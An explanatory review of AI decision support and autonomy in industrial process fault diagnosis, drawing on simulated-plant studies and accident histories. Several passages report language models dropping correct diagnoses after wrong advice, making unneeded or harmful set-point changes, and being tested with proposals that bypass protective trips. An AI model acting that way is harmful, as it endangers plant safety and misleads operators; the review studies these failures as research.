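# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous decision support in industrial process diagnosis: where the human should stay in control

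## What is fault diagnosis in an industrial process, and how can it be shared with a machine?

Fault diagnosis means finding the cause of abnormal readings in an industrial process. When a pump fails or a heat exchanger clogs in a chemical plant, refinery or power station, the operators see only the effects, such as rising pressure, a filling tank or an unstable temperature. They have to work out the cause and then decide what to do. Engineers have long built software to help, using statistics and, more recently, large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Software that proposes a diagnosis or an action to a person is called decision support. Some newer systems act without a person's approval. Whether a system should act alone depends on the fault, the action and the time available.

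### The control room

The operator supervises the process and responds to alarms, usually from a room some distance from the equipment. Screens there show readings from sensors across the plant, such as temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. Automatic control loops make most moment-to-moment adjustments. Each loop compares a reading with a target, called the set point, and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. The operator changes set points and starts and stops equipment.

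*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests AI operators on a simulated plant that shows the layers on a small scale. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone, and a distillation column purifies the product. Eight control loops hold temperatures, pressures and levels steady. The next layer is a set of 22 alarms, which go off when a reading crosses a limit. Eleven protective functions make up a simulated safety instrumented system. In a real plant, this is separate equipment, with its own standards and legal duties, that trips the process automatically at a fixed limit. The reactor normally runs at about 336 K (63 °C). At 348 K the protective logic shuts off the heating and starts emergency cooling, whatever the operators are doing. Six of the eleven functions stop the whole plant.

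The alarm limits lie inside the trip limits, so the operator gets some warning before a trip. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), an American trade magazine, counts alarms among the first layers of protection, working alongside relief valves, dikes and safety instrumented systems. But an alarm protects the plant only if someone responds to it well.

When Vyas and Mercangöz simulated 20 plant fault scenarios with no one intervening, 18 ended in a plant stop. The time available to respond varied widely. The plant tripped about seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns condensed liquid to the column, but about three hours after a pressure sensor began to read low. A trip is much better than an explosion, but it is expensive (the simulation assumes $20,000 for each shutdown and restart), so operators try to fix the problem first.

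Operators can use written procedures and ask colleagues for help when diagnosing a fault. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) simulated a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and an on-screen procedure for each. In one scenario, a temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section. The operator first adjusts a cooling-water flow by hand, which does not help, and then asks the supervisor, who replies that nobody can fix the problem from the control room. A field operator goes out to the equipment while the control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating by adjusting the temperature of its cooling water.

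### From alarm to action

That scenario combines four jobs. Detection means noticing that something is abnormal, and diagnosis means finding the cause. Then someone chooses an action, and someone or something carries it out.

Detecting a fault is the easier part for a computer, because it only needs a model of normal operation and a limit on how far readings may stray from it. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes the next step, finding the fault's source, as "considerably more challenging".

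A correct diagnosis is also not enough to decide what to do. If a pump has failed and a healthy spare is available, the operator starts the spare. But if a valve has jammed half shut, commanding it to open further does nothing, so the operator has to reduce whatever is building up behind it. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an AI system can name the fault correctly and still recommend a step that makes the process trip sooner. The right step depends on which equipment still works, what the procedures allow and how close the process is to its limits.

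### Why diagnosis is hard

The same symptom can have several causes. In the simulated reactor of *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a cooling valve stuck nearly closed limits cooling in the same way as fouling, the build-up of deposits on a heat-transfer surface. A temperature trend alone is not enough to tell which fault has occurred, and therefore whether to work on the valve or clean the surface.

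Control loops make faults even harder to diagnose. A loop holds its reading at the set point, so a fault may barely disturb that reading. The evidence appears instead in the adjustments the controller makes. When Vyas and Mercangöz warmed the cooling water to their distillation column by 3 K, the column pressure strayed by at most 0.011 bar, which few people would notice, but the cooling-water valve went from about 60% open to 69%.

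Control can mask severe faults too. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, cut off one of the feeds in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with predefined faults that researchers use as a standard diagnostic test. The responses of the reactor pressure and the cooling-water valve each stayed within the 95% band for normal operation, and the fault showed up only when the researchers analysed several responses together. This was a proof of concept with ten runs per condition, but in general, the better a process is controlled, the less any single reading reveals about a fault.

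Sensors also fail, and a control loop acts on a false reading as it would on a true one. One of the faults in *OperAItor* makes the reactor pressure read 1.2 bar too low. To bring the reading back up to the set point of 3.0 bar, the controller closes the vent and lets the true pressure rise towards 4.2 bar, past the 4.0 bar at which the protective logic acts. The pressure looks normal on the operator's screen. The simulated trips use the true state of the process, so the sensor fault affects the controller but not the trips. This is the main reason for keeping control and protection separate.

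One broken pump can set off several alarms as its effects spread, and none of them may point to the pump. In the accident at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, on 24 July 1994, operators faced both a false indication and a flood of alarms. A lightning storm had upset several units. The outlet valve of one vessel was shut while the control system showed it open, and liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the relief system into a flare line, a pipe for burning off excess gas, which could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the trouble began. The accident summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists an excessive number of alarms and control-room graphics that gave no overview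 of the process. An overview might have made it easier to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving.

### A reactor that reads hot

Suppose a reactor's contents give off heat, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the tank. A control loop measures the temperature inside and opens the cooling valve when the reading is too high. Then the reading starts to rise and doesn't stop.

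The cooling water may have become too warm, the cooling valve may be sticking, or the temperature sensor may be drifting, which means that its reading slides away from the true value. These are all stock test cases. The Tennessee Eastman fault list in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) includes both a jump in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water and a sticking reactor cooling valve. *Quantum Computing Assisted Deep Learning for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) uses a drifting reactor temperature sensor. Once the reading is climbing, the operator's screen would look roughly like this:

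| | Warm cooling water | Sticking cooling valve | Drifting temperature sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's demand for cooling | High | High | High |
| Cooling-water flow | High, matches the demand | Stays put or moves in jumps | High, matches the demand |
| Water temperature entering the jacket | High | Normal | Normal |
| Water temperature leaving the jacket | High | High | Low |
| A second thermometer in the reactor | Agrees: hot | Agrees: hot | Disagrees: cooler than normal |
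| Response | Cut the feed so that less heat forms; get colder water | Cut the feed; send a field operator to free or bypass the valve | Take the loop off automatic; go by the second thermometer; replace the sensor |

An operator is likely to see the top row first, but it is no use for diagnosis. The other rows help only if the plant has the necessary instruments. For instance, many valve position readings may show the position the controller commanded, while the operator needs to know the valve's actual position.

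Timing adds to the confusion, because a fault may not show at first. When the cooling water gets warmer, the controller opens the valve to compensate and the temperature does not rise. Lippi and colleagues also tried this fault, and their test could not distinguish the plant with warmer water from a healthy one. They count that as a success, since the controller was still compensating and an alarm would have been a nuisance. The operator needs to deal with the fault once the valve is fully open and cannot provide more cooling. A drifting sensor is also hidden at first, because the controller keeps the reading at its set point, but it does this by cooling a reactor that was never hot.

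Mistaking one cause for another can have minor or very dangerous consequences. An operator who blames the water when the sensor is drifting will cut the feed to a reactor that is already too cold and lose some production. Blaming the sensor when the valve is stuck is more dangerous, because the operator will disregard a real rise in temperature. If the reaction speeds up as it warms, it can then enter thermal runaway, releasing heat faster and faster. The safety instrumented system should shut the plant down before that happens, if its own sensors and valves work.

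### Dividing the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. The first, information acquisition, is gathering and filtering readings. For the hot reactor, software might bring the cooling-water flow and the second thermometer's reading to the front of the screen when the alarm goes off. Fault diagnosis belongs to the second stage, information analysis, which turns the readings into an assessment, for example that the valve is probably sticking. The third, action selection, is choosing a response, such as cutting the feed by a fifth, and the fourth, action implementation, is making that change.

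A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage. At the analysis stage, for example, it might list five possible causes or name just one. The degree of automation is how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. We can use it to rank some systems, but not to say that one is twice as automated as another. Other systems can't be ranked against each other. One that names a single cause and stops there does more analysis than one that gives a vague diagnosis and a list of possible actions, but the second also covers a later stage.

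Suppose the software's output is "cooling valve sticking, cut feed by a fifth". There are four common ways of handling it, in rising degree of automation:

- Under *advice*, the message appears on the screen and the operator makes the change, does something else or does nothing.
- Under *approval*, the software has the change ready and carries it out once the operator agrees. This is what human-in-the-loop means here: nothing happens until a person approves it.
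- Under a *veto arrangement*, the system cuts the feed after a fixed delay, say two minutes, unless the operator stops it.
- Under *autonomous operation*, it diagnoses the fault and cuts the feed without waiting for anyone.

Moving from approval to veto is the big step because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator misses the message while on the phone to a colleague in the field, the feed stays where it was under advice or approval, which is bad if the valve really is stuck. Under veto or autonomy, the system reduces the feed, which wastes production if the sensor was at fault. A veto also requires time for the operator to respond. Two minutes is a short delay when a fault takes three hours to trip the plant, but a long one when it takes seven minutes.

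Some systems at the autonomous end work in simulation. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents, programs in which a language model picks the next steps, running a stirred-tank reactor much like the one above. One agent takes the symptom of a fault, possibly a cooling valve stuck closed, and selects the state the plant should move to. Another works out new set points for the control loops. Autonomous systems usually still have limits. The agents in *OperAItor* can change set points and production rate, start spare pumps and request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, but they cannot alter or bypass the trips.

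The stages can also be automated separately. Software can diagnose a sticking valve and show the evidence, while the operator chooses and carries out the action. A safety instrumented system acts with full autonomy but makes no diagnosis. It trips the reactor when the temperature exceeds a limit, whatever the cause. Whether a person should stay in control is therefore too broad a question to ask about a plant, and often about a single fault, because the answer can differ between stages.

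Sharing diagnosis with a machine brings its own kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, as when an operator reads "sensor drift" and never checks the second thermometer. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when an operator ignores the heat caused by a stuck valve because the software diagnosed sensor drift. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a valve sticks but no message appears and the operator doesn't notice.

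Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the process and where it is heading. An operator who only sees that the hot reactor's temperature is normal lacks this awareness. The operator also needs to know that the temperature is normal only because the cooling valve is 95% open, and that the cooling water is still getting warmer.

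## How well does AI diagnose and correct process faults without a person?

In simulated plants, AI systems now identify the right cause of a fault most of the time, and the best keep the plant running through faults that would otherwise shut it down. They also raise false alarms, fail to use correct advice from other software and sometimes disturb a process that needed no correction. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, and the researchers have not compared their systems with human operators.

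### Two kinds of diagnostic software

A specialist model is a statistical or machine-learning classifier trained on data from one kind of process. For the Tennessee Eastman process, it typically takes in 52 measurements and valve settings and gives a probability for each fault on a fixed list. Engineers train it on simulated runs with known faults. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) used a neural network of this kind, which correctly identified 68% of the difficult faults. Pooling predictions from several copies trained on different parts of the data raised this to about 74%.

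A specialist model can only choose from its list of faults. If a pipe leaks and leaks aren't on the list, the model still has to pick something, and it may assign that choice a high probability. Because the model outputs only a label and a number, researchers have tried to show operators the reasons for its choice. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied two methods that score how much each reading contributed to a classifier's decision. The methods mostly picked out the same readings, which helped to locate the part of the plant where the fault had occurred. An operator may still have to find the cause within that part. In the hot reactor, for example, a sticking valve and warm cooling water would both point to the cooling system.

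A language model can read text such as a summary of the sensor data, the active alarms, a page of the manual and the output of other programs, and then write a diagnosis in sentences. It needs no training on the plant's past faults. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) joined a language model to a statistical detector for the Tennessee Eastman process. The detector learns how the readings normally vary together, flags departures from that pattern and lists the variables that contributed most. The language model then explains the alarm.

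Khan and colleagues wanted to help with previously unseen faults, for which a specialist model has no label. But the language model's explanation depends on the detector's list of variables. Control loops can shift a fault's effects from the broken equipment to a distant valve, and the language model may then write a sensible explanation of the wrong variables.

### Can a language model improve on the specialist?

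A plant could install both a specialist diagnostic tool and a language model, and let the language model make the final decision. The language model might catch some of the tool's mistakes, since it can compare each prediction with the evidence. Kim (2026) tested whether this works in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*.

The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. The faults included the loss of a feed, warmer cooling water at the reactor and a sticking cooling-water valve at the condenser. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received a numerical summary of the 52 variables and descriptions of the plant and the possible faults. The specialist was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Kim trained it on 300 other runs and finalized the procedure before running the test.

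Each language model answered three times. It first saw only the evidence. Kim then sent the same question again, because a language model can change its answer for no apparent reason, and such changes should not count as an effect of advice. The third time, Kim added one line to the question giving the specialist's prediction.

| | Correct, all 150 runs | Correct, 125 faulty runs | False alarms, 25 normal runs |
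|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% | 59% | 5% |
| Language models with the specialist's prediction | 77.43% | 75% | 10% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% | 91% | 56% |

The figures for faulty runs follow from Kim's counts. The prediction helped the language models considerably, but the plant would have got more correct diagnoses without the language models. The gap of 5.9 percentage points has a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.0, so its size is uncertain.

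The specialist and the unaided language model were each right on some cases the other got wrong. A perfect selector, which always picked the right answer when either one gave it, would have scored 92.76%. Such a selector can't be built because it would need to know the right answers in advance, but its score shows how much a better way of choosing between the two could gain.

Testing seven language models on 150 runs each gave 1,050 cases. In 295 of them, only the specialist was right at first, and the language models did not adopt its correct answer in 140, which Kim calls missed corrections. In another 99, only the language model was right at first, and it switched to a wrong answer in 15, which Kim calls harmful acceptances. If the language models had always copied the specialist, they would have corrected the 140 missed cases but got wrong the 84 in which they had rightly kept their own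 answer. Teaching a language model to distrust its tools would have addressed the harmful acceptances, which were far fewer than the missed corrections.

However, the specialist called 14 of the 25 normal runs faulty. Language models that had correctly answered "normal" kept that answer in 80 of the 94 cases where the specialist disagreed. Overall accuracy understates the value of keeping those answers, because only one run in six was normal, whereas a real plant is healthy most of the time. If 95 of every 100 runs were normal and the error rates stayed the same, the specialist would be right 46% of the time and the language models alone 94%. But a program that always answered "normal" would score 95%, so plant operators have to look at missed faults and false alarms separately. The specialist's false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 25 normal runs, and Kim chose this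 specialist partly because it disagreed with the language models often enough to study. A better specialist might raise far fewer false alarms.

The average also hides large differences between the language models. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 97% of the specialist's correct answers, but kept only 3 of its own 12 correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, and performed as well as the specialist both before and after receiving the specialist's advice. No model was good at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

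Kim tried several remedies. Telling the language models to weigh both sources and defer to neither cut harmful acceptances from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161. Also reminding them of their first answer eliminated harmful acceptances, but missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy fell to 72.2%. In four of the models, a higher reasoning setting raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but combined accuracy by only 2.2, a gain that could be due to chance. Using a different specialist left a similar gap.

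The prompt's wording may have affected the result. The extra line gave no track record for the specialist, and it described the specialist's prediction as a prior and "not itself physical evidence", which could have led the models to discount it. Kim also did not test a separate program trained to decide which source to trust in each case. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against pasting one system's output into the other's prompt, which is the easiest way to join them.

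Kim ran smaller tests on four other datasets. Three contain vibration recordings from bearings, and for these the specialists were again random forests, another standard type of classifier. Two of the bearing datasets gave 22 comparisons with enough data to judge. The combination clearly beat the better single source in one, was clearly worse in three, and showed no clear difference in the other 18. On the third bearing dataset, every combination scored below the better source, though the specialists made too few mistakes for a firm conclusion.

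Wrong advice from a person can also lead a language model to abandon a correct diagnosis. In that third dataset, Kim told the models that an engineer who had inspected the machine suspected a different fault. This overturned about a third of their correct diagnoses, after allowing for random changes. Evidence that showed the vibration frequencies typical of each bearing part cut the figure to about a tenth. But on another of the bearing datasets, richer evidence raised false alarms from 26% to 88%. In the last dataset, which came from a real tool for etching semiconductor wafers, wrong advice overturned 6 of 23 correct diagnoses. Such reversals are a concern for systems built around dialogue with an operator.

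### Good reports of wrong diagnoses

Liang and Sin gave the language model less freedom. When an operator types a question, the language model runs the diagnostic networks to answer it. If the single network gives one fault a probability of at least 95%, the language model should report that fault. Otherwise, it should run the group of networks and report the alternatives too.

The study tested ten language models on 100 samples from the Tennessee Eastman process, half of them uncertain. Even models that followed the rule every time scored no higher than about 0.83 for accuracy. That score gives half a mark when the report mentions the true fault only as an alternative, so the share of correct first answers may be lower. The networks' diagnoses limited the score because the language models had no other information about the fault. The language models could not correct the networks' errors,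 but those that followed the rule kept the networks' correct answers. In Kim's test, the language models interpreted the data themselves and often kept their interpretation when it was wrong.

A report can score highly for writing quality even when its main diagnosis is wrong. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed sample 4201 as fault 15, with about 30% confidence, and listed faults 21 and 9 as alternatives. The true fault was one of the alternatives, so the answer got half a mark for accuracy. A second language model, used as the judge, gave the report 5 out of 5 for quality.

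The report deserved credit for admitting its uncertainty, but it told the operator to check for symptoms of faults 15 and 21 without saying what those symptoms were. An operator with a hot reactor needs to know which valve or thermometer to look at. The judge gave this vague advice full marks, even though its instructions covered clarity and usefulness for decisions. The marks don't measure how often operators accept a well-written wrong answer.

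### From diagnosis to action

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* describes a loop for acting on a diagnosis. The system takes the current readings and the suspected fault, and looks up the relevant equipment, limits and procedures. A language model then proposes an action, and a validator (a rule set or simulation) checks it before the system carries it out. If the validator rejects the action, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a pre-programmed safety response takes over. Once an action passes, the system carries it out, monitors the readings and can restart the loop if the fault persists.

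*From Detection to Action* tests such a loop with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and the older GPT-4o-mini. In the simulated stirred-tank reactor, GPT-4.1-mini found an action that passed the validator in 28 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 23 of 30. A run counted as a failure if it triggered the safety response, even if the plant kept running. Runs took an average of 52 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 43 seconds with GPT-4o-mini.

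The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had the most trouble with a cooling valve stuck nearly closed. It handled the fault in four of ten runs, while GPT-4.1-mini handled it in all ten, after an average of about two rejected proposals. In another scenario, fouling slowly weakened the cooling. The control loop opened the cooling valve to its limit, but the temperature kept rising. Cutting the feed worked because less heat formed, though it also reduced production somewhat.

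The second test plant mixes liquids in four tanks. In the published breakdown, which covers ten runs for each of five faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The paper's totals are 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, but ten runs per model are missing from the breakdown. GPT-4o-mini never left out equipment it needed, but it switched on equipment it should have left off. When the main pump was worn, one step of the system correctly planned a route around it, but the next step turned the pump on. After a rejection, the model often repeated the mistake.

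These success rates leave out diagnosis, since the system received the fault's location as an input. Vyas and Mercangöz did test diagnosis on their reactor and distillation plant. Their statistical detector confirmed three of four trial faults within two minutes and the fourth, a gradually failing vent valve, after eight and a half. At the moment of detection, hand-written rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario. Several scenarios had two or three faults at once, and identifying one counted as a success. Most errors involved faults that look alike early on, such as a blocked vent and a pressure sensor that gives wrong readings.

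Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With a validator and agents running on one of three language models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B), it stopped in five to eight. In these runs, the agents made decisions only at the start of a fault and after major new alarms or pump failures. A failed pump was usually easy to handle because the agent could start the spare. Leaks from the vessel that collects condensed liquid and loss of cooling at the condenser were much harder. In the four scenarios with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A system facing such a fault should recognise that no other response will work and either call for help or shut down in an orderly way.

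### Can it run a whole plant?

The strongest result so far comes from *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026). Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, tested a general-purpose language model on the Tennessee Eastman process. The model received roughly what an operator would have: the alarms, the trends, the distance to each limit and a simulator for trying out actions. It ran whenever a new alarm went off and every two simulated hours. It could not move valves directly, but it could change set points within limits, switch on protective controls that engineers had designed in advance, run approved procedures, do nothing or shut down the plant.

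The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. With only the ordinary control loops, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, operating autonomously and set to reason at length, kept the plant within all limits for the full 48 simulated hours in all 39 runs, at about $2.32 per run. The much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also operating autonomously, succeeded in all 39.

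An existing type of advanced controller, designed by experts for this plant, also kept it running in all 39 runs, with more production in the dangerous ones. Sonnet 5 ran one of the feeds about 19% lower, which kept the plant slightly further from the pressure limit. The language model's advantage is that nobody had trained it on this plant or told it the controller's logic, but it relied on protective controls that engineers had already built. Alhazmi did not test faults that no existing control or procedure could fix.

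Sonnet 5 named the right cause in all 15 dangerous runs and in 85% of the 39 runs overall. The scoring was generous because the system could call the model up to 12 times in a run and needed only one correct diagnosis. A simple table of rules linked to alarms kept the plant within its limits just as well in the dangerous runs but found the cause in only 2 of the 15. So a plant can stay within its limits without a correct diagnosis if the right protective control is ready and something switches it on, but an engineer would still need the diagnosis to repair the fault.

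A wrong diagnosis did lead to a trip in the hardest scenario, where the mix of reactants had changed while production was high. With less reasoning, Sonnet 5 blamed a sticking valve and switched on the wrong protective control. One vessel overfilled, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. With more reasoning, Sonnet 5 found the true cause and kept the plant running. This comparison rests on a single pair of runs.

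Alhazmi ran four versions of the system a total of 156 times, and the plant tripped in three of those runs. One was the run with the misdiagnosis just described. In another, GLM-5.2 first diagnosed a fault correctly but then changed its diagnosis. In the third, GLM-5.2 mistook a passing disturbance for a combination of faults and made a series of changes that drained a vessel. The plant would have been fine with no intervention. Overall, the AI intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action. It did no serious harm in 41 of those 42, though in a real plant each change could reduce production and distract the operators.

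The display also affected the model's performance. In one scenario where the plant was supposed to switch to a different product grade, Sonnet 5 at first did nothing, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. The screen showed the target next to the measurement but not the difference between them. Once the software added the difference, the model corrected the grade every time.

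### What the validators caught and missed

Validators differ in which errors they can detect. A rule-based validator checks whether the equipment exists, whether the procedure allows the action and whether the values are in range. It is fast, but it can't detect that a temperature target is out of reach because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can, because it applies the action to a model of the plant and runs the model forward. A third option is to have another language model assess the action.

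Vyas and Mercangöz compared these. Their rule-based validator requires the agent to cite evidence, name the hazard and follow the written procedure. Their simulation looks 30 minutes ahead. A combined version applies the rules and then compares the forecast with what would happen if the agent did nothing. For this it uses a safety margin. For an upper limit:

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

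The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The reactor normally runs at about 336 K and its protective limit is 348 K, so at 342 K the margin is about 0.5. The combined validator rejects an action if the plant would cross a limit, or if the action would make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action.

The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped. In the first column the agent could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the others it acted only at the start of a fault and after major new events.

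| Validator | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second opinion from the same language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Validators helped most when the language model was weak or could act repeatedly, and made little difference for the other models. Each number comes from a single pass through the scenarios, so a difference of one or two stops may be luck. The rules may also have helped Llama, the smallest model, by prompting it to act at all. When a single pump failed, Llama started the spare within two and a half minutes with the rules but did nothing without them.

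The simulation rejected proposals mostly because they would not restore normal operation within 30 minutes. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the first proposal passed only 3% of the time. The system could still use the best of the rejected proposals if it was better than doing nothing. The rules rejected proposals mostly for documentation errors, such as procedure steps in the wrong order or citations of evidence that was not on record. Vyas and Mercangöz also tested the rules with 20 deliberately improper proposals. The rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a protective function, and let eight through.

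Some of the actions the agents carried out made things worse. In one scenario, a vessel was leaking, and an agent with no validator lowered the vessel's target level, so the plant drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. In another scenario, the hydrogen vent was failing. The agent kept cutting production and changing the pressure target, and a second instance of the same language model approved the changes. The plant stopped nearly an hour after the fault was over because the changes had drained a vessel elsewhere in the process. The second instance may miss the same problems as the agent, and it did not calculate how the plant would respond.

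When Alhazmi removed the validator, Sonnet 5 still kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs. With the validator in place, the simulation had never blocked any of the model's proposals, and the other checks had stopped only three, all at or just past a fixed limit. These results reflect well on the model, but the validator also failed to prevent any of the three trips in the wider set of runs. Each action looked acceptable on its own, and the damage built up over hours. The validator's simulator also had no information about the true disturbance, so it could forecast a safe outcome for an action that later contributed to a trip.

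A simulator has the same weakness with any fault its builders did not foresee. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that its validator can test actions only against faults that someone has already modelled. Yet a plant would most want a reliable check on unfamiliar faults. Vyas and Mercangöz used a simulator that matched their plant exactly, including its faults. No simulator could match a real plant that well, so their simulation results are close to a best case.

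A slow validator can also approve the right action too late. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the AI worked. With GPT-5 nano, a decision took an average of 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with the rules and 118 with the simulation. With Mistral 7B on a local computer, a decision with the simulation took an average of 405 seconds. If the plant had kept running, the fastest fault would have stopped it by then, counting the time for detection.

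### From the simulator to a real plant

Alhazmi notes that no published study has measured how much performance such systems lose when they move from a simulator to a real plant. Real sensors fail in ways that the test scenarios leave out, and Alhazmi's scenarios had no sensor faults. Kim concludes that the language models in the diagnostic tests should not run autonomously. Alhazmi is more confident, partly because Alhazmi counted runs in which the plant stayed within its limits, while Kim counted correct labels. A plant with good protective controls can stay within its limits despite many wrong labels.

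Installation brings its own difficulties. Many critical chemical plants keep their control networks off the internet, as Liang and Sin point out, so they can't use a language model that runs on a supplier's servers. They need one that runs on site, and the open models that allow this did worse in Liang and Sin's comparison than the commercial ones. (That comparison used models from 2025 or earlier, and open models have improved since.)

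According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, the largest cost is likely to be the database of equipment, limits and procedures. Someone has to build it for each plant, and people still have to review the safety-critical parts. Because a supplier can change a language model without notice, the tutorial recommends recording the model version used for each decision and replaying a set of past faults after every update to check whether the system still handles them.

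These results also suggest questions for suppliers of such systems. "Autonomous" could mean that the product changes set points by itself, or only that it writes a recommendation without prompting. If it acts by itself, the buyer needs to know which changes it can make and what happens when its proposals fail. A supplier that counts cases rescued by a pre-programmed safety response as successes will report a higher success rate than the researchers here would.

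The buyer can learn little about false alarms from a demonstration on known faults, and so should also ask for results from long periods of normal operation. The fairest comparison is with the best system the plant could use instead. For diagnosis, that may be the specialist model without the language model, and for control, it may be a well-designed conventional controller.

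## Why keep a person in the decision?

People who want an operator to approve a machine's diagnosis usually give one or more of five reasons. The operator knows things that no sensor records. The operator and the machine make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. A person can reason about faults that never appeared in the software's training data. Someone has to be accountable for decisions that trade production against safety. Someone also has to be able to take over when the machine fails. The operator's extra knowledge and the need for accountability are the strongest reasons, though neither always requires an operator to approve each action. Relying on the operator to take over has a serious problem, because an operator who rarely diagnoses faults loses the practice needed to do so.

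The tests of AI on simulated plants did not include a comparison with operators, so much of the detailed evidence on how people diagnose comes from accident investigations. These are a biased sample, because no one writes a long official report when an operator spots a bad sensor and fixes it. But they show how experienced people can reach a wrong diagnosis and stick to it for hours.

### Three wrong diagnoses

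Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania to let off pressure from the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed.

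At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes after the turbine tripped, according to Physics Today (1980). The operators soon saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. They had learned to hold that level steady and feared that the system would fill completely with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core lost its covering of water and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have survived, even with a valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

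A diagnostic aid could have compared the level with the pressure. The rising level suggested too much water, but the pressure was falling, as it would with a leak. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had seen the same combination in September 1977, when a valve of the same kind stuck open. They too had interfered with the emergency pumps. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the regulator passed the lesson on to other plants.

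An aid would have helped only if its builders had known that lesson. The regulator and the industry had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, so a list of faults drawn up in 1978 might well have left out this small leak. Software that treated the light as evidence of the valve's position would have repeated the operators' mistake. The President's Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a major accident, but it identified other causes as fundamental, including their training and confusing procedures.

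On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a 170-foot (52 m) distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while letting almost none out. The main level instrument covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and its reading was wrong. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 78%, or 7.9 feet, and falling, when the liquid was actually at 158 feet. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed these events in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

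A second high-level alarm had failed to sound. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal. When the pressure rose, the crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier start-ups. Liquid then overflowed from the top and escaped through a vent stack. The vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring 180.

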